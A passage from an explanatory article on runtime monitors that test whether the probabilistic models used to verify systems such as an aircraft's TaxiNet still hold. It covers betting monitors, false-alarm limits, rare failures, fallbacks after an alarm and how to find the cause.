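Errors that begin late are harder to detect. Suppose the success rate is 0.85 for 1,000 steps, which the model allows, and then rises to 0.95. By then the bet of 1.1 or 0.4 has lost so much that it needs about 1,300 more steps to reach 20, instead of 67. A learning monitor can avoid such losses by betting neutrally while its estimates lie inside the model's intervals, but old data can then delay detection. After 1,000 steps at 0.75, its estimate of the overall rate would need another 1,000 steps at 0.95 to rise above 0.85.

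Restarting the monitor every morning with a wealth of 1 would help, but the 5% limit would then apply to each day separately, allowing a false alarm every 20 days on average. Kurečka and colleagues mention a more refined tool, the e-detector, which statisticians designed to detect changes that occur at an unknown time.

Permanent protection against false alarms also slows detection when the run is short. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a team can use a threshold below 1/α if it commits to a fixed number of steps. This would suit a taxi run of known length, but the team could lose its protection against false alarms if it monitored for longer than planned.

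Rare disasters are harder to monitor for. If the model puts the chance of a crash at no more than one in a million per run, but the true chance is one in 10,000, a thousand runs will probably produce no crash and no alarm. A bet on crashes could raise an alarm at the first crash, but too late to prevent it. A team can instead monitor a more frequent event that tends to come before a crash, such as a large steering correction, if the model makes predictions about it.

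The monitor must also be able to observe what the model predicts. Checking TaxiNet's error rates requires the aircraft's true position, but the aircraft uses TaxiNet because it doesn't always know that position. The airline could instead model the sequence of estimates and monitor whether each one is plausible given the earlier ones. But if a knocked camera shifts every estimate by a metre, the estimates will still change smoothly, and the monitor may well miss the fault. Occasionally comparing the estimates with a satellite position or a surveyed marker would be more likely to reveal it.

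Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that, without assumptions about the environment, a record of good predictions supports only claims about the model's accuracy "thus far". Their monitor does show how much remains uncertain. Suppose a model predicts a 75% success rate for every move, and about 75% of moves have succeeded. At 95% confidence, their formula gives the average success probability so far to within about eight percentage points after 1,000 moves and two points after 10,000. An operator who sees a range of 67% to 83% after 1,000 moves is less likely to be overconfident than one who sees only a green light.

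### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the model is wrong, but not necessarily that the system is in danger. In the example, the agent's moves to the right succeed more often than the model allows. Even so, the proof of safety no longer applies to the system, so the operator needs another reason to let the system keep running.

The usual response to an alarm is to switch to a fallback, which should not depend on the assumption that failed. If the alarm suggests that TaxiNet is misreading the centre line, the aircraft can stop and the pilot can take over. If a car's monitor detects that the road is more slippery than the model allows, an emergency stop designed for a dry road may itself be unsafe.

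The fallback also has to start early enough. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after a violation only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Suppose the network asks for 0.5 litres a second in the tank with 95 litres, but a faulty valve delivers a full litre. The tank is full after five seconds, and the next check comes after ten. If the engineers know that the valve never delivers more than twice the requested flow, they can halve the largest inflow the network may request, to 0.25 litres a second. Without a known limit, the monitor can still start the fallback as soon as it detects the problem, but there is no guarantee that this will be soon enough.

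A betting monitor lets the operator respond in stages. If the model is right, the chance that wealth ever reaches 5 is at most 20%, so the operator could slow down at 5 and stop at 20. Slowing down disrupts little, so the extra false alarms at the lower threshold are tolerable.

Other monitors use a model to predict danger. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor uses an interval model learned from simulated runs to estimate the highest probability of a violation that the model allows, and raises an alarm if that probability is too high. The estimate is cautious only if the true probabilities lie inside the model's intervals. The aircraft would therefore benefit from a validity monitor as well. If the validity monitor raises an alarm, the crew should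 stop relying on low estimates of risk from the danger monitor.

Once the system is safe, the team can look for the cause. In a mixture monitor, the lists of weights whose wealth grew the most show which features the model got wrong. The team might then widen the model's intervals and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the monitor for the new model should start again with a wealth of 1 and use only new data.
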